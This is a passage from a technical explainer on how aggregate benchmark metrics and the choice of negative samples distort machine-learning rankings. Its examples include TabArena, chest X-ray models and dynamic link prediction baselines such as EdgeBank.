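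Other benchmarks from 2026 support the finding about vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) aimed to establish, independently of model performance, that people could solve its questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in models, on 2,876 short questions that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 (10.6 percent). Claude Fable 5, which ranked high on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3.5 percent. Those models are older than the leaders in Kelly and colleagues' study, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

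### Task weights that nobody chose

Benchmarks with many tasks usually combine the task scores with a plain average, which treats every task as equally important. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In its overall score, a task about understanding sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning.

Averaging over questions instead of tasks doesn't avoid the problem, because the weights then depend on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 families. They removed 64 because too few people could solve the original question and another 115 after a quality check, mostly for problems such as ambiguous wording or unclear images. Three of the planned categories lost all their questions. Vision ended up with 51 families, and reasoning and language with 18, so vision counts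 almost three times as much in the overall score, although nobody chose that weighting.

In this case, replacing the accidental weights with equal weights for the four categories changes the scores but leaves all 18 models in the same order.

Tasks with equal weight in an average can have very unequal effects on the ranking. Suppose ten models all score between 88 and 90 percent on a reading task and between 40 and 70 percent on a logic task. Reading scores can account for at most 1 point of the difference between two models' averages, while logic scores can account for up to 15, so the ranking depends almost entirely on logic.

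*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect and similar ones. Tasks that share data give extra weight to that kind of data. VTAB, a benchmark of 19 vision tasks, uses the same artificial images for counting objects and judging distance. Scores without an upper limit can also dominate an average. On a set of Atari video games, programs do so much better than people at a few games, such as Atlantis, that those games largely determine the mean. Many researchers have therefore switched to the median, which ranks the programs in a different order.

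Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks matters by recalculating rankings from existing results with some tasks left out. They had scores for 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different lists of the top three.

Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreement on other benchmarks. VTAB divides its tasks into everyday photos, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of how well a model understands a scene's structure. Among 32 models, each category had a different winner. On Long Range Arena, which compares models designed for very long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they list separately. They also report four rankings that each leave out one of those tasks, and two of these rankings have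 a new winner.

These rankings change only because the weights differ, since the models and their answers stay the same. But the counts include even the narrowest wins. Some of the six winners on SuperGLUE may have scored so close together that retraining the same models would have reordered them.

### Strengths that a leaderboard misses

Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) addressed that objection in *Lost in Aggregation*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, by testing whether each lead was larger than chance would explain. They studied TabArena, a benchmark that covers 51 datasets and 27 models that make predictions from tables of data, such as customer records. TabArena splits each dataset into training and test parts many times, so every model has a series of matched scores on every dataset. They call a model *irreplaceable* on a dataset if it has the lowest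 average error there and is significantly better than each of the other 26.

Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. One was CatBoost, a decision-tree method, which did badly on many datasets but was unmatched on a few. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 looked similar on the leaderboard, but each was irreplaceable on several datasets where the other was not. Someone who treated them as interchangeable would lose accuracy on those datasets.

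The researchers then added imaginary models to the leaderboard to test how it ranks them. A model that came sixth on every dataset would take first place both on average rank and on Elo, the chess-style rating that TabArena uses as its main metric. It would not be the best choice for any dataset, but every real model has enough bad results to fall behind it. A model that came first on slightly more than half of the datasets and last on the others would miss the top ten on four of the five main metrics. On average rank, for example, coming first half the time and last half the time among 28 models gives 14.5, exactly in the middle.

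RealMLP, a neural network, is a real example of a steady model. It topped the leaderboard when TabArena first came out in 2025. In the new analysis, it matched the best model on only 2 of the 51 datasets and was irreplaceable on none, but it rarely did much worse than a typical competitor. The comparison is a little unfair to RealMLP because several strong models joined the benchmark after it held first place, and some of them may now beat it on datasets it used to win.

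The leaderboard is still a reasonable guide for someone who has to pick one model without trying others. Tschalzev and colleagues agree that standard averages are good at identifying safe defaults. The averages are less useful to someone with time to test several models on their own data, who should include a few with uneven results. They also understate the value of research that produces a method with a rare strength.

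Whether a model counts as irreplaceable depends on which other models are in the benchmark, so adding a near-copy could end that status without changing the model's performance. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge that a test may find no significant difference between two models because there is too little data to detect one. They also warn that TabSTAR's unusual strengths may come from having trained on some of the benchmark's datasets.

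### Rankings at a new hospital

A model can do well on a test by relying on a pattern that exists only in the data its developers collected. Burnell and colleagues mention an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but was using the backgrounds and the watermarks that named each photo's source. Researchers call such patterns *spurious correlations*, and they are an obvious reason why good test results fail to carry over to new data.

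When researchers compared many models, the ones that did better on data like their training data usually did better on data from elsewhere too, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Many researchers therefore believed that spurious correlations were uncommon in practice. If models were gaining much of their accuracy from such correlations, the ones with the highest scores on data like their training data should have done worse on other data.

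In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) checked whether the regularity also holds within parts of the new data. In their most striking case, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy on the old and new data had a correlation of 0.86, so the ranking carried over well on average.

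Next the researchers searched for a set of new images on which the correlation would be as low as possible. They used records of which models had got each image right, then checked the result on models they had not used in the search. They found 55,000 images, 77 percent of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that had done better on the old data tended to do worse on these images.

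It may seem impossible for 77 percent of the images to point one way and the total to point the other. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen:

| | Selected images (77%) | Other images (23%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, better on the old data | 70% | 95% | 75.8% |
| Model B, worse on the old data | 72% | 60% | 69.2% |

As with the day and night photos, a large gap on the smaller part outweighs a small gap on the larger one.

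Salaudeen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the reversal. Randomly chosen sets of images kept the strong positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the reversal doesn't come merely from hard or mislabelled cases. It weakened but persisted when the models used for the search had entirely different designs from those used for the check. The reversed part made up about half of a collection of online comments, about a quarter of a set of wildlife photos and only 6 percent of a set of sketches.

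Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 is a tendency with many exceptions and does not by itself establish that the top model came last. In the invented example, the better model on the old data is only slightly worse on the selected images, a difference a doctor might never notice.

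An algorithm picked the 55,000 images because they produced a reversal, so they are also not an ordinary group of patients. Salaudeen and colleagues found that certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were more common among them, at 68 percent compared with 61 percent of all the new images, and that the mix of sex and race differed too. But these differences are too small for a hospital to tell from a patient's record whether the reversed ranking applies to that patient. The results on faces in *Gender Shades* are easier to act on because the researchers defined the groups before they looked at the errors.

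The study found both a changed ranking and poor carry-over, even though the overall ranking carried over well. It doesn't show that the best models had a dangerously weak slice, because a correlation doesn't measure how many diagnoses they got wrong.

The reversal did not appear in general-purpose image-and-text models that were not specifically trained for the task. On the selected X-rays, their correlation was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as a sign of robustness. These models may have seen neither hospital's images before, or they may have seen both, since many of the collections are public. In either case, the results would not compare familiar data with unfamiliar data.

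## How the choice of negatives sets the score

The test cases in image and language benchmarks exist before anyone scores a model, but in dynamic link prediction, evaluators have to invent at least half of them, because the negatives are events that never happened. Their choice of negatives can make the test nearly trivial or very hard, even when the model and the recorded events stay the same.

### Why random negatives are easy

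The usual rule for choosing negatives keeps the sender and time of a real event and draws another receiver at random. Most of these negatives join two nodes that never interact. One popular test network records a month of edits by roughly 8,200 editors on 1,000 Wikipedia pages. These editors and pages could form 8.2 million pairs, but only 18,257 pairs, or 0.2 percent, have any edits. A model can therefore reject most random pairs just by checking whether the editor has edited the page before.

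Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, suspected that this explained the field's near-perfect scores. To test the idea, they built *EdgeBank*, a baseline without learned parameters. It stores every edge seen so far and scores a pair of nodes 1 if their edge is stored and 0 otherwise. A second version drops edges older than a fixed window the length of the test period.

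"Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction" compared EdgeBank with five neural models on 13 networks. When the negatives had randomly chosen receivers, the best neural model had an AUC of 0.99 on Wikipedia, and EdgeBank had 0.91. On LastFM, which records people listening to songs, EdgeBank's 0.84 beat four of the five models, which scored between 0.50 and 0.73. Only CAWN, a model that samples short walks through the network's past, did better, with 0.97.

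Poursafaei and colleagues then drew negatives from edges that had occurred during training but were absent at the time of the prediction. They argue that this is closer to what people want to know, since it is more useful to predict that a regular commuter flight won't run this week than that no plane will fly from the North Pole to the South Pole. Against these negatives, CAWN's AUC on LastFM fell from 0.97 to 0.40, worse than guessing, although its five runs varied a lot. TGN, another neural model, rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.77. On a network of trade between countries, where CAWN had scored 0.96 with random negatives, no neural model scored above 0.61, while the windowed EdgeBank scored 0.81.

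The models whose results most resembled EdgeBank's tended to lose the most when the negatives changed. This is weak evidence because there were only five models, but it fits the idea that much of their success came from memorising edges.

### Three categories and six rules

Romero and colleagues worked out more detailed rules in 2024. They define the *birth time* of a node or edge as the time of its first event in the whole record, and its *death time* as the time of its last. They then sort nodes and edges into three categories by comparing these times with the cutoff time. A *Historical* node or edge dies before the cutoff, so it is active only in the training period. An *Inductive* one is born at or after the cutoff. An *Overlap* one is born before the cutoff and dies at or after it, so it is active in both periods.

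The sizes of these categories vary greatly. These are the counts when the last 15 percent of events form the test:

| | Historical | Overlap | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student messages (UCI), edges | 17,069 | 657 | 2,570 |
| Wikipedia, edges | 13,667 | 2,046 | 2,544 |
| Enron e-mail, edges | 1,914 | 724 | 487 |
| Enron e-mail, nodes | 43 | 138 | 3 |

Each category can supply negatives in two ways. Suppose Ann e-mails Bob at 9:02 on a day in the test period. An edge rule replaces both people, while a destination rule replaces only Bob. Both rules keep the time the same.

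| Rule | The negative compared with Ann's message to Bob |
|---|---|
| Historical Edge | Two people who corresponded only before the cutoff |
| Overlap Edge | Two people who corresponded both before and after it |
| Inductive Edge | Two people who corresponded only after it |
| Historical Destination | Ann and someone active only before the cutoff |
| Overlap Destination | Ann and someone active both before and after it |
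| Inductive Destination | Ann and someone active only after it |

The destination rules apply whether or not Ann ever writes to the replacement, so many of their negatives are pairs that never interact. Romero and colleagues also define three rules that replace the sender, but their experiments use only the six rules in the table.

### What the rules do to AUC

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers shows how much the rule matters. Romero, De Bie and Lijffijt (2023), in *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs*, compared TGN with two simple baselines on three networks. TGN keeps a summary of each node's past, updates it as events arrive, and combines it with information from the node's neighbours. The baselines were EdgeBank and *Preferential Attachment*, which counts each node's past events and multiplies the two counts, so that pairs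 of busy nodes get high scores. These are the AUCs:

| Network | Method | Random destination | Historical Destination | Inductive Destination | Historical Edge | Inductive Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | TGN | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.626 |
| | EdgeBank | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.554 | 0.054 | 0.554 |
| | Preferential Attachment | 0.503 | 0.437 | 0.720 | 0.161 | 0.544 |
| Wikipedia | TGN | 0.972 | 0.894 | 0.908 | 0.790 | 0.663 |
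| | EdgeBank | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.303 | 0.803 |
| | Preferential Attachment | 0.833 | 0.440 | 0.879 | 0.477 | 0.693 |
| Enron | TGN | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.671 |
| | EdgeBank | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.758 | 0.258 | 0.758 |
| | Preferential Attachment | 0.527 | 0.502 | 0.951 | 0.338 | 0.688 |

On Wikipedia, TGN's AUC falls from 0.972 with random destinations to 0.663 with Inductive Edge negatives, and both baselines then beat it. The same happens on Enron, but on the student messages TGN stays ahead under every rule. A rule's difficulty may also depend on the network. Compared with random destinations, Historical Edge negatives lower TGN's AUC by 0.18 on Wikipedia but raise it slightly on Enron.

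The most striking win for a baseline is on Enron with Inductive Destination negatives, where Preferential Attachment scores 0.951 and TGN 0.826. Preferential Attachment does well because someone with no past events has a count of zero, so every pair that includes a newcomer scores zero. Romero and colleagues suggest that TGN may overrate newcomers because it uses information from their neighbours. But Enron has only three Inductive nodes when the last 15 percent of events form the test set, so this comparison depends on how the methods score a handful of employees and is poor evidence about newcomers in general.

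The 2024 experiments added the Overlap rules, a second neural model (DyRep), and the LastFM and MOOC networks. MOOC records students using online course material. Romero and colleagues found that AUC was generally higher when they replaced only the destination, and generally lowest with Overlap negatives. Overlap nodes and edges appeared earlier, which raises the scores models give them, and they are still in use, so a model can't score them low for being out of date. EdgeBank beat both neural models on LastFM under the two Inductive rules. TGN usually beat DyRep, but DyRep was ahead on LastFM, UCI and Enron with Overlap Destination negatives.

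Preferential Attachment scores are not comparable across the two papers. In 2023 the method was a product of event counts, but the 2024 paper defines it as 1 if both nodes have appeared before and 0 otherwise. Romero and colleagues report in 2024 that it beat all three other methods on Enron with Overlap Destination negatives, which is puzzling under their definition. Such a negative scores 1 whenever its sender has appeared before, because its receiver always has. The real event can never score higher than the negative, so the AUC can't exceed 0.5. Either the other three methods all scored below 0.5, or the experiment used a different version of the baseline.

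### Why EdgeBank falls below chance

EdgeBank gives only two scores, so two numbers determine its AUC. Let p be the share of positives whose edge is in its memory, and q the same share for negatives. A positive wins when its own edge is in memory and the negative's isn't, which is true of p(1 − q) of the comparisons. The two tie when both edges are in memory or neither is. Counting ties as half gives:

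AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

With random negatives in a sparse network, q is close to 0 and the AUC is about ½ + p/2. With Historical Edge negatives, every negative is in memory, so q is 1 and the AUC is p/2, which is below ½ unless every positive is in memory too.

The Wikipedia figures in the 2023 table fit the formula exactly. The AUC of 0.303 with Historical Edge negatives gives a p of 0.606. With q at 0, the formula then predicts ½ + 0.303, or 0.803, which is EdgeBank's AUC with random destinations. On Enron, the Historical Edge AUC of 0.258 gives a p of 0.516 and a prediction of 0.758, which matches both Inductive columns. Enron's AUC with random destinations is lower, at 0.707, which implies that about 10 percent of those negatives were in memory. That is plausible for a company where 9 percent of all possible pairs correspond at some point. EdgeBank's answers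 for the real events are the same in every column, so the negatives account for the whole difference between 0.303 and 0.803 on Wikipedia.

The formula also helps explain a conflict between two papers. On the student messages, EdgeBank's AUC of 0.054 implies that only 11 percent of the test messages were between pairs in its memory. The test period has about 9,000 messages and 2,570 new edges, so a memory updated after every message would have contained the pair for about 71 percent of the messages. EdgeBank's memory in the 2023 experiment therefore seems to have stopped growing at the cutoff, whereas Poursafaei and colleagues kept updating theirs. Their "inductive" rule draws negatives from new edges that appeared earlier in the test period, so an updated memory contains them. EdgeBank's AUC on Wikipedia is 0.43 under that rule and 0.803 under Romero and colleagues' Inductive Edge rule,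 so comparing the two papers by rule name would give a very wrong impression of the baseline.

The formula does not fit all the reported results. Poursafaei and colleagues report AUCs of up to 0.55 for the full-memory EdgeBank with historical negatives, but the AUC cannot exceed 0.5 if every negative was in memory. Their implementation must differ from their description in some detail.

An AUC far below 0.5 still contains information. Reversing EdgeBank's scores on Wikipedia, for example, would turn 0.303 into 0.697. Yu and Ha show that this is a general problem with samplers that favour some candidates over others. They prove that the best score to assign a candidate depends on the ratio of two probabilities: the chance that the candidate is the real receiver, and the chance that the sampler draws it as a negative. A model that estimated the first probability perfectly could therefore score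 lower than one that also accounted for the second.

One test used a tiny model whose only input was whether the pair had interacted before. With random negatives on Wikipedia, training gave that input a weight of +3.2. When all the negatives came from the sender's own past receivers, the weight became −8.7 on the same recorded edits. Past interaction now counted against a candidate, because any candidate without a history with the sender had to be the real one.

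### Why the sender's activity cancels out

The same ratio shows what random destinations leave out. Because Zhang and colleagues treat a real event as a decision to act followed by a choice of receiver, its probability is a product:

P(sender, time) × P(receiver, given sender and time)

A random-destination negative copies the sender and time from a real event, so its probability is:

P(sender, time) × P(sampler draws this receiver)

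Models in this field usually learn to tell positives from negatives with a standard classification loss. With unlimited data and model flexibility, the score that minimises this loss is the logarithm of the ratio of an event's probability among positives to its probability among negatives. P(sender, time) appears in both probabilities and cancels. If the sampler draws all receivers equally often, only the choice of receiver affects the ranking. In a payment network, this test doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish an account that sends money every minute from one that has been idle for a year, because each real payment is compared only with made-up payments from the same account at the same moment.

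The proof shows only that this kind of training never rewards a model for learning about activity. A trained model may still contain information about activity that it picked up while learning something else. The proof also applies to anything else the sampler holds fixed. For example, negatives normally have the same timestamp as their positive, so a model isn't rewarded for predicting when the whole network will be busy.

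Historical and inductive negatives can have a different sender from the real event, and when they do, how active each sender is matters. Zhang and colleagues calculate a node's current rate of activity from a weighted sum of its past events, using a formula with fewer than 20 parameters. The weights fade over time at several different speeds. They fitted the formula both to the moments when nodes acted and to the periods when they didn't.

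With historical negatives on LastFM, the formula alone reached an average precision of 93.2 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for the neural model DyGFormer. Adding the formula's output to the scores of four trained models, without retraining them, improved all 20 combinations of model and network with historical negatives. TPNet, another neural model, rose from 83.4 to 93.0 percent on Wikipedia and, in a further test, from 62.9 to 88.2 percent on the trade network.

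The correction strengths chosen on validation data support the proof. With random negatives, applying no correction worked best in 123 of 130 cases, while with historical negatives, applying some correction worked best in 111 of 130. The correction didn't help everywhere. It left TPNet's score on Canadian parliament votes unchanged and slightly lowered its score on United Nations votes for nodes that had not appeared in training.

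Part of the gain probably comes from the sampler. Historical sampling picks old edges whether or not their senders are still active, so it produces many negatives with dormant senders, which an activity formula can easily reject. A bank that compares possible payments across all its accounts faces a similar problem and could use the correction. The correction wouldn't help an e-mail program that suggests recipients to Ann, because her activity raises every candidate's score by the same amount.

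### What the models have learned

If models can score highly by memorising edges, it is worth testing directly what they have learned. In *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025) tested eight neural models, including TGN, DyRep, CAWN and DyGFormer, on eight basic properties of networks. They trained more than 6,500 models on real networks and on artificial ones that isolated a single property.

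One experiment gave every training event the same timestamp, which removed nearly all information about time. TGN's AUC on the standard Wikipedia test fell only from 0.985 to 0.967, and on Enron from 0.908 to 0.904. Other models depended much more on the timestamps, and CAWN's AUC on Wikipedia fell from 0.989 to 0.625. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score on a forecasting test with almost no information about when events happened.

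All eight models learned preferential attachment, the tendency of nodes with many links to gain more. In artificial networks built on this principle, the average predicted probability of a new link rose from about 0.1 for the least connected nodes to between 0.6 and 0.7 for the most connected. Learning this tendency helps a model distinguish real links from negatives with randomly chosen receivers, because most of those receivers are not popular.

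None of the models learned to predict the right number of links. When Hayes and colleagues asked for predictions on all possible pairs, models trained on the usual mix of examples predicted far too many links, often by several orders of magnitude. Training with more negatives reduced the number until the models predicted almost no links. A benchmark that compares each real event with one negative can't reveal this fault because it never tests the full set of pairs.

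The models were also poor at telling which way a message went. After normal training on the student messages, most models gave a message and its reverse probabilities within 0.02 of each other in about half of the cases. Some models also had trouble with networks that alternated between two fixed patterns. When the patterns came from the student messages, CAWN and DyGFormer gave high scores to every edge that had ever appeared, much as EdgeBank would, but they told the patterns apart on Enron. GraphMixer and TCL learned the alternation after a few repetitions.

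The finding that no model learned recency calls for more caution. Hayes and colleagues showed the models ten sets of random edges in sequence, with each edge appearing only once. The models then gave old and recent edges about the same score. But recent edges were no more likely to return in this data, so preferring them would not have improved a model's predictions. The experiment shows that the models have no built-in preference for recent edges, but not whether they could learn one from data where recency matters.

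### Whether any rule gives the true score

One objection to Romero and colleagues' categories is that they depend on data from after the cutoff. On the day of the cutoff, nobody knows which pairs have written to each other for the last time, so nobody could list the Historical edges. A model in use would never have to score a set of candidates chosen this way.

This limits what the scores mean. Historical Edge negatives are all pairs that have stopped interacting, so the score measures how well a model recognises that a pair has stopped. Overlap Edge negatives are pairs that will interact again or have recently done so, and the difficulty is mostly in predicting when they interact. Neither score estimates how often the model will be right in use, where the candidates are a mixture of kinds. The tests are still fair, because the models never receive the categories, and any negative requires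 some hindsight to know that the event didn't happen.

The mixture also has no natural proportions. When the positives stay the same, the AUC on a mixture of negatives is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the mixture. TGN scored 0.790 on Wikipedia with Historical Edge negatives and 0.663 with Inductive Edge negatives, so an evaluator could report any figure between the two by choosing the mix.

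Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. If evaluators draw negatives uniformly from all possible pairs, they get an unbiased estimate of the AUC from comparing every positive with every pair, but hardly anyone needs to know that AUC. On Wikipedia, 99.8 percent of the possible pairs never interact. A model could lose every comparison with the other 0.2 percent, which include all the plausible candidates, and its AUC would fall by only 0.002.

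Some sampling rules avoid using knowledge of later events. *StreamTab* draws historical negatives from pairs that interacted before the current batch of events but not during it, and treats the sampling rule as part of the task definition. It makes sense to read published scores this way too, because current benchmarks use very different rules. According to *ClockRace* (2026), the Temporal Graph Benchmark compares each real edit on Wikipedia with all the other pages, but on its review, flight and cryptocurrency networks it uses an equal mix of the sender's past receivers and random ones. A newer benchmark, TGB-Seq, uses 100 random receivers. *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (2026) analyses the benchmarks separately for this reason.

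The number of negatives also affects the score. If a model ranks the true page 50th out of 1,000, a random sample of 20 negatives will contain on average only one page that scores higher, so the true page will usually rank near the top. Yu and Ha compared six models with 20 random negatives and with every possible receiver. On three of four datasets, at least one pair of models changed places between the two tests. On LastFM, CRAFT led DyGFormer with 20 negatives, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.428 to 0.416, but DyGFormer led by 0.081 to 0.064 against all receivers. Most of the order stayed the same, and some of these leads were small compared with the variation between training runs.

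Ranking every receiver removes the choice of negatives, but it still holds the sender and the time fixed, so by Zhang and colleagues' argument it can't show whether a model can predict who is about to act. That doesn't matter for a program that suggests pages to an editor who is already at work. For other uses, *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity* (2026) recommends testing with several kinds of candidates. Its additional test drew recently active receivers as candidates more often, and a simple method based on closeness in the past network remained competitive with neural models.

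## Differences between edges and between nodes

True events can differ as much as the negatives do. An e-mail between colleagues who write every day is much easier to predict than the first e-mail between two strangers, and e-mails involving an employee with years of messages are easier to predict than those involving someone who joined last week. Familiar pairs and busy people produce most of the events, so they dominate an average over all events.

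### Repeats and first contacts

To predict repeat contact, a model has to estimate whether an existing tie is still active. It can use the pair's history, such as how often and how recently they have been in touch. Two people with no past contact have no such history, so the model has to use the network around them, such as the contacts they share.

Pairs are also much less likely to make first contact than to interact again. In the Facebook data that Junuthula and colleagues studied, 27 percent of pairs with earlier contact interacted in an average 90-day period, compared with 0.14 percent of pairs without any. Among authors at the machine-learning conference NIPS, the yearly figures were 3.1 percent and 0.0083 percent.

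The researchers therefore proposed scoring the two tasks separately. They tested four methods. TS-Adj uses only a pair's own past contacts and gives more weight to recent ones. TS-AA uses shared contacts, and TS-Katz uses paths of any length between two people. SBTM sorts people into groups and estimates how likely contact is within and between the groups. These are the results on Facebook:

| Method | AUC, all pairs | AUC, first contacts | Precision-recall area, first contacts | AUC, repeats | GMAUC |
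|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Adj | 0.780 | 0.500 | 0.0012 | 0.705 | 0 |
| TS-AA | 0.777 | 0.712 | 0.0144 | 0.560 | 0.040 |
| TS-Katz | 0.879 | 0.768 | 0.0148 | 0.579 | 0.047 |
| SBTM | 0.799 | 0.700 | 0.0044 | 0.649 | 0.031 |

TS-Adj is the best of the four methods at predicting repeats and no better than guessing at first contacts, yet its overall AUC of 0.780 looks respectable. All four methods have a higher AUC over all pairs than on either task alone, because most of the comparisons in the pooled figure are between a repeat and a pair that had never interacted, which are easy to tell apart. The cause is the same as for the hospital model that used only each patient's ward.

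Junuthula and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for first contacts, because true links are so rare. They recommend AUC for repeats, because the imbalance is milder and it matters whether a model can detect lapsed links. At NIPS, more than 85 percent of one year's co-author links were gone the next year.

For readers who want one number, they combine the two in a metric called GMAUC:

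GMAUC = √[ (PRAUC_new − b) ÷ (1 − b) × 2 × (AUC_prev − 0.5) ]

PRAUC_new is the precision-recall area for first contacts, AUC_prev is the AUC for repeats, and b is the share of never-linked pairs that form a link, which is also the precision-recall area that random guessing would get. Each factor is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For TS-AA, the first factor is (0.0144 − 0.0012) ÷ (1 − 0.0012), or 0.0132, and the second is 2 × 0.060, or 0.12. The square root of their product is 0.040.

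The geometric mean gives a score of 0 to any method that can do only one of the tasks, so TS-Adj drops to last place. TS-AA moves from last on overall AUC to second. An ordinary average would have depended almost entirely on repeats, because the numbers there are much larger.

GMAUC is still a single number, so it can hide how well a method does on each task. On the NIPS data, TS-Katz had the highest GMAUC although it was not the best method at either task. The formula also fails for methods that do worse than guessing. If only one factor is negative, the square root is undefined. If both are negative, their product is positive, and the method gets a positive score despite doing worse than guessing on both tasks. Anyone who reports GMAUC should also report its two parts.

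### Distance between two nodes

Some first contacts are harder to predict than others, as the Facebook data showed. Two people with a shared contact are at distance 2, because the shortest path between them has two links. Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla (2015), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods*, measured how AUC changes with this distance on four networks.

Their clearest example is Condmat, a co-authorship network of 13,873 physicists. They compared PropFlow, which scores a pair by the chance that a short random walk from one person reaches the other, with preferential attachment, based here on each person's number of links. Over all pairs, PropFlow had an AUC of 0.85 and preferential attachment 0.79. But PropFlow's overall AUC was 36.2 percent higher than its AUC at its best single distance, which was therefore only about 0.62. PropFlow did better than preferential attachment at distance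 2 and worse at every other distance.

PropFlow's scores fall as distance grows, so it ranks near pairs roughly ahead of far ones. Very few of the far pairs are true links, and they inflate the AUC as easy random negatives do. Only 214,616 of Condmat's 148.2 million negatives were at distance 2, so a random sample of 30,000 negatives would include about 43 of them. Yang and colleagues found that deleting every negative at distance 2 changed the AUC by only 0.2 percent, although the main task of a program that suggests new collaborators is to distinguish true links from negatives at this distance.

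Sampling more evenly across distances doesn't solve the problem. A 2011 Kaggle contest used a test set with similar numbers of positives and negatives at each distance. When Yang and colleagues sampled their own networks this way, preferential attachment overtook PropFlow on Condmat, by 0.88 to 0.86. On Facebook, preferential attachment had led by 0.86 to 0.80, but PropFlow now led by 0.99 to 0.98. As with the Historical and Overlap categories, no system in use would encounter such a mix. Reporting each distance separately avoids having to choose a mix.

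Kalyani, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, ran a broader comparison of 58 methods on 24 datasets drawn from 15 networks. For every positive, they drew negatives at the same distance, so that a method could not score well just by rejecting distant pairs. They ranked the methods separately at distances 2 and 3 and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

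For AUC, τ ranged from −0.18 to 0.40 on the datasets where methods had to recover randomly removed links, and from 0.11 to 0.66 on those where they had to predict later links. Even at a τ of 0.40, about 30 percent of method pairs rank in the opposite order at the two distances. Neither distance was consistently easier.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The dataset with the lowest τ, from Facebook friendships, had 8,796 positives at distance 2 but only 17 at distance 3, and an e-mail dataset had only 11 at distance 3. A ranking of 58 methods on 11 links would change a lot with a different 11 links. Small samples don't explain as easily why τ was also only 0.39 on the later links of Mathoverflow, a forum for mathematicians, which had 4,889 positives at distance 3.

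### Future links and missing links

Many tests of link prediction ignore time. They remove some links at random and check whether a method can find them, which resembles filling gaps in an incomplete record more than forecasting. Kalyani and colleagues ran both this kind of test and a forecasting test on nine networks with recorded times. For the forecasting test, they built the network from the earliest 75 percent of interactions and used the new links in the rest as positives. For the random-removal test, they removed 10 percent of the links.

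The two tests often favoured different methods. At distance 2, τ between the AUC rankings was below 0.5 on seven of the nine networks, including 0.18 for messages between college students and 0.03 for conversations at a conference. It was above 0.7 only for a map of internet connections and activity on an online course. At distance 3, it was close to 0 on three of the six networks with enough data. Someone who wants to forecast new contacts therefore can't rely on a leaderboard built from randomly removed links.

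Surprisingly, the methods usually scored higher on future links than on missing ones. Kalyani and colleagues suggest that random removal destroys information about the order in which links formed. More training examples could also explain part of the advantage. Forty-eight of the 58 methods trained a classifier on part of the labelled test pairs, and the forecasting test had more of these pairs on every network (3,977 positives against 441 for one set of e-mails). Those 48 methods are also variants of just three ways of representing nodes, so their results are far from independent, and the study's very small p-values make the findings look more certain than they are.

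### Scoring each node's own list

A social network that suggests contacts to Ann needs a good list for Ann. A metric that pools all pairs can look excellent while most people's lists are poor. Menand and Seshadhri (2024), in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, proposed a measure that scores every node's list separately. Its name, VCMPR@k, stands for vertex-centric max precision recall, and the formula is:

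VCMPR@k = (true links among the node's top k predictions) ÷ (the smaller of k and the node's number of true links)

The true links are those held out for testing, and the list excludes links that the model saw in training. Suppose Ann could form a link with any of 10,000 people and forms 4. A model ranks those four people 3rd, 11th, 60th and 1,000th. Only one is in the top 10, so her VCMPR@10 is 1/4, or 0.25. If she had 40 true links and 3 were in the top 10, her score would be 3/10, or 0.3.

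Dividing by the smaller number avoids penalizing people for having few links. Ann can have at most 4 correct names among 10, so a perfect list would give her a precision of only 0.4 but a VCMPR@10 of 1.

Ann's AUC makes her list look much better. The four people have 2, 9, 57 and 996 negatives ranked above them, an average of 266 out of 9,996, so the AUC is 0.973.

Menand and Seshadhri compared 12 *node embeddings* and three simpler methods, some of which appear in the table, on ogbl-collab, a network of 235,000 researchers linked by joint papers. A node embedding represents each node as a short list of numbers, 128 in these experiments. The score for a pair of nodes is usually the dot product of their lists, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The benchmark recommends the metric Hits@50, which ranks all pairs in a single list and gives the share of true links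 that score higher than the 50th-highest-scoring unlinked pair.

| Method | AUC | Average VCMPR@10 | Hits@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOP-Rec | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| BoostNE | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Role2Vec | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| HPE | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
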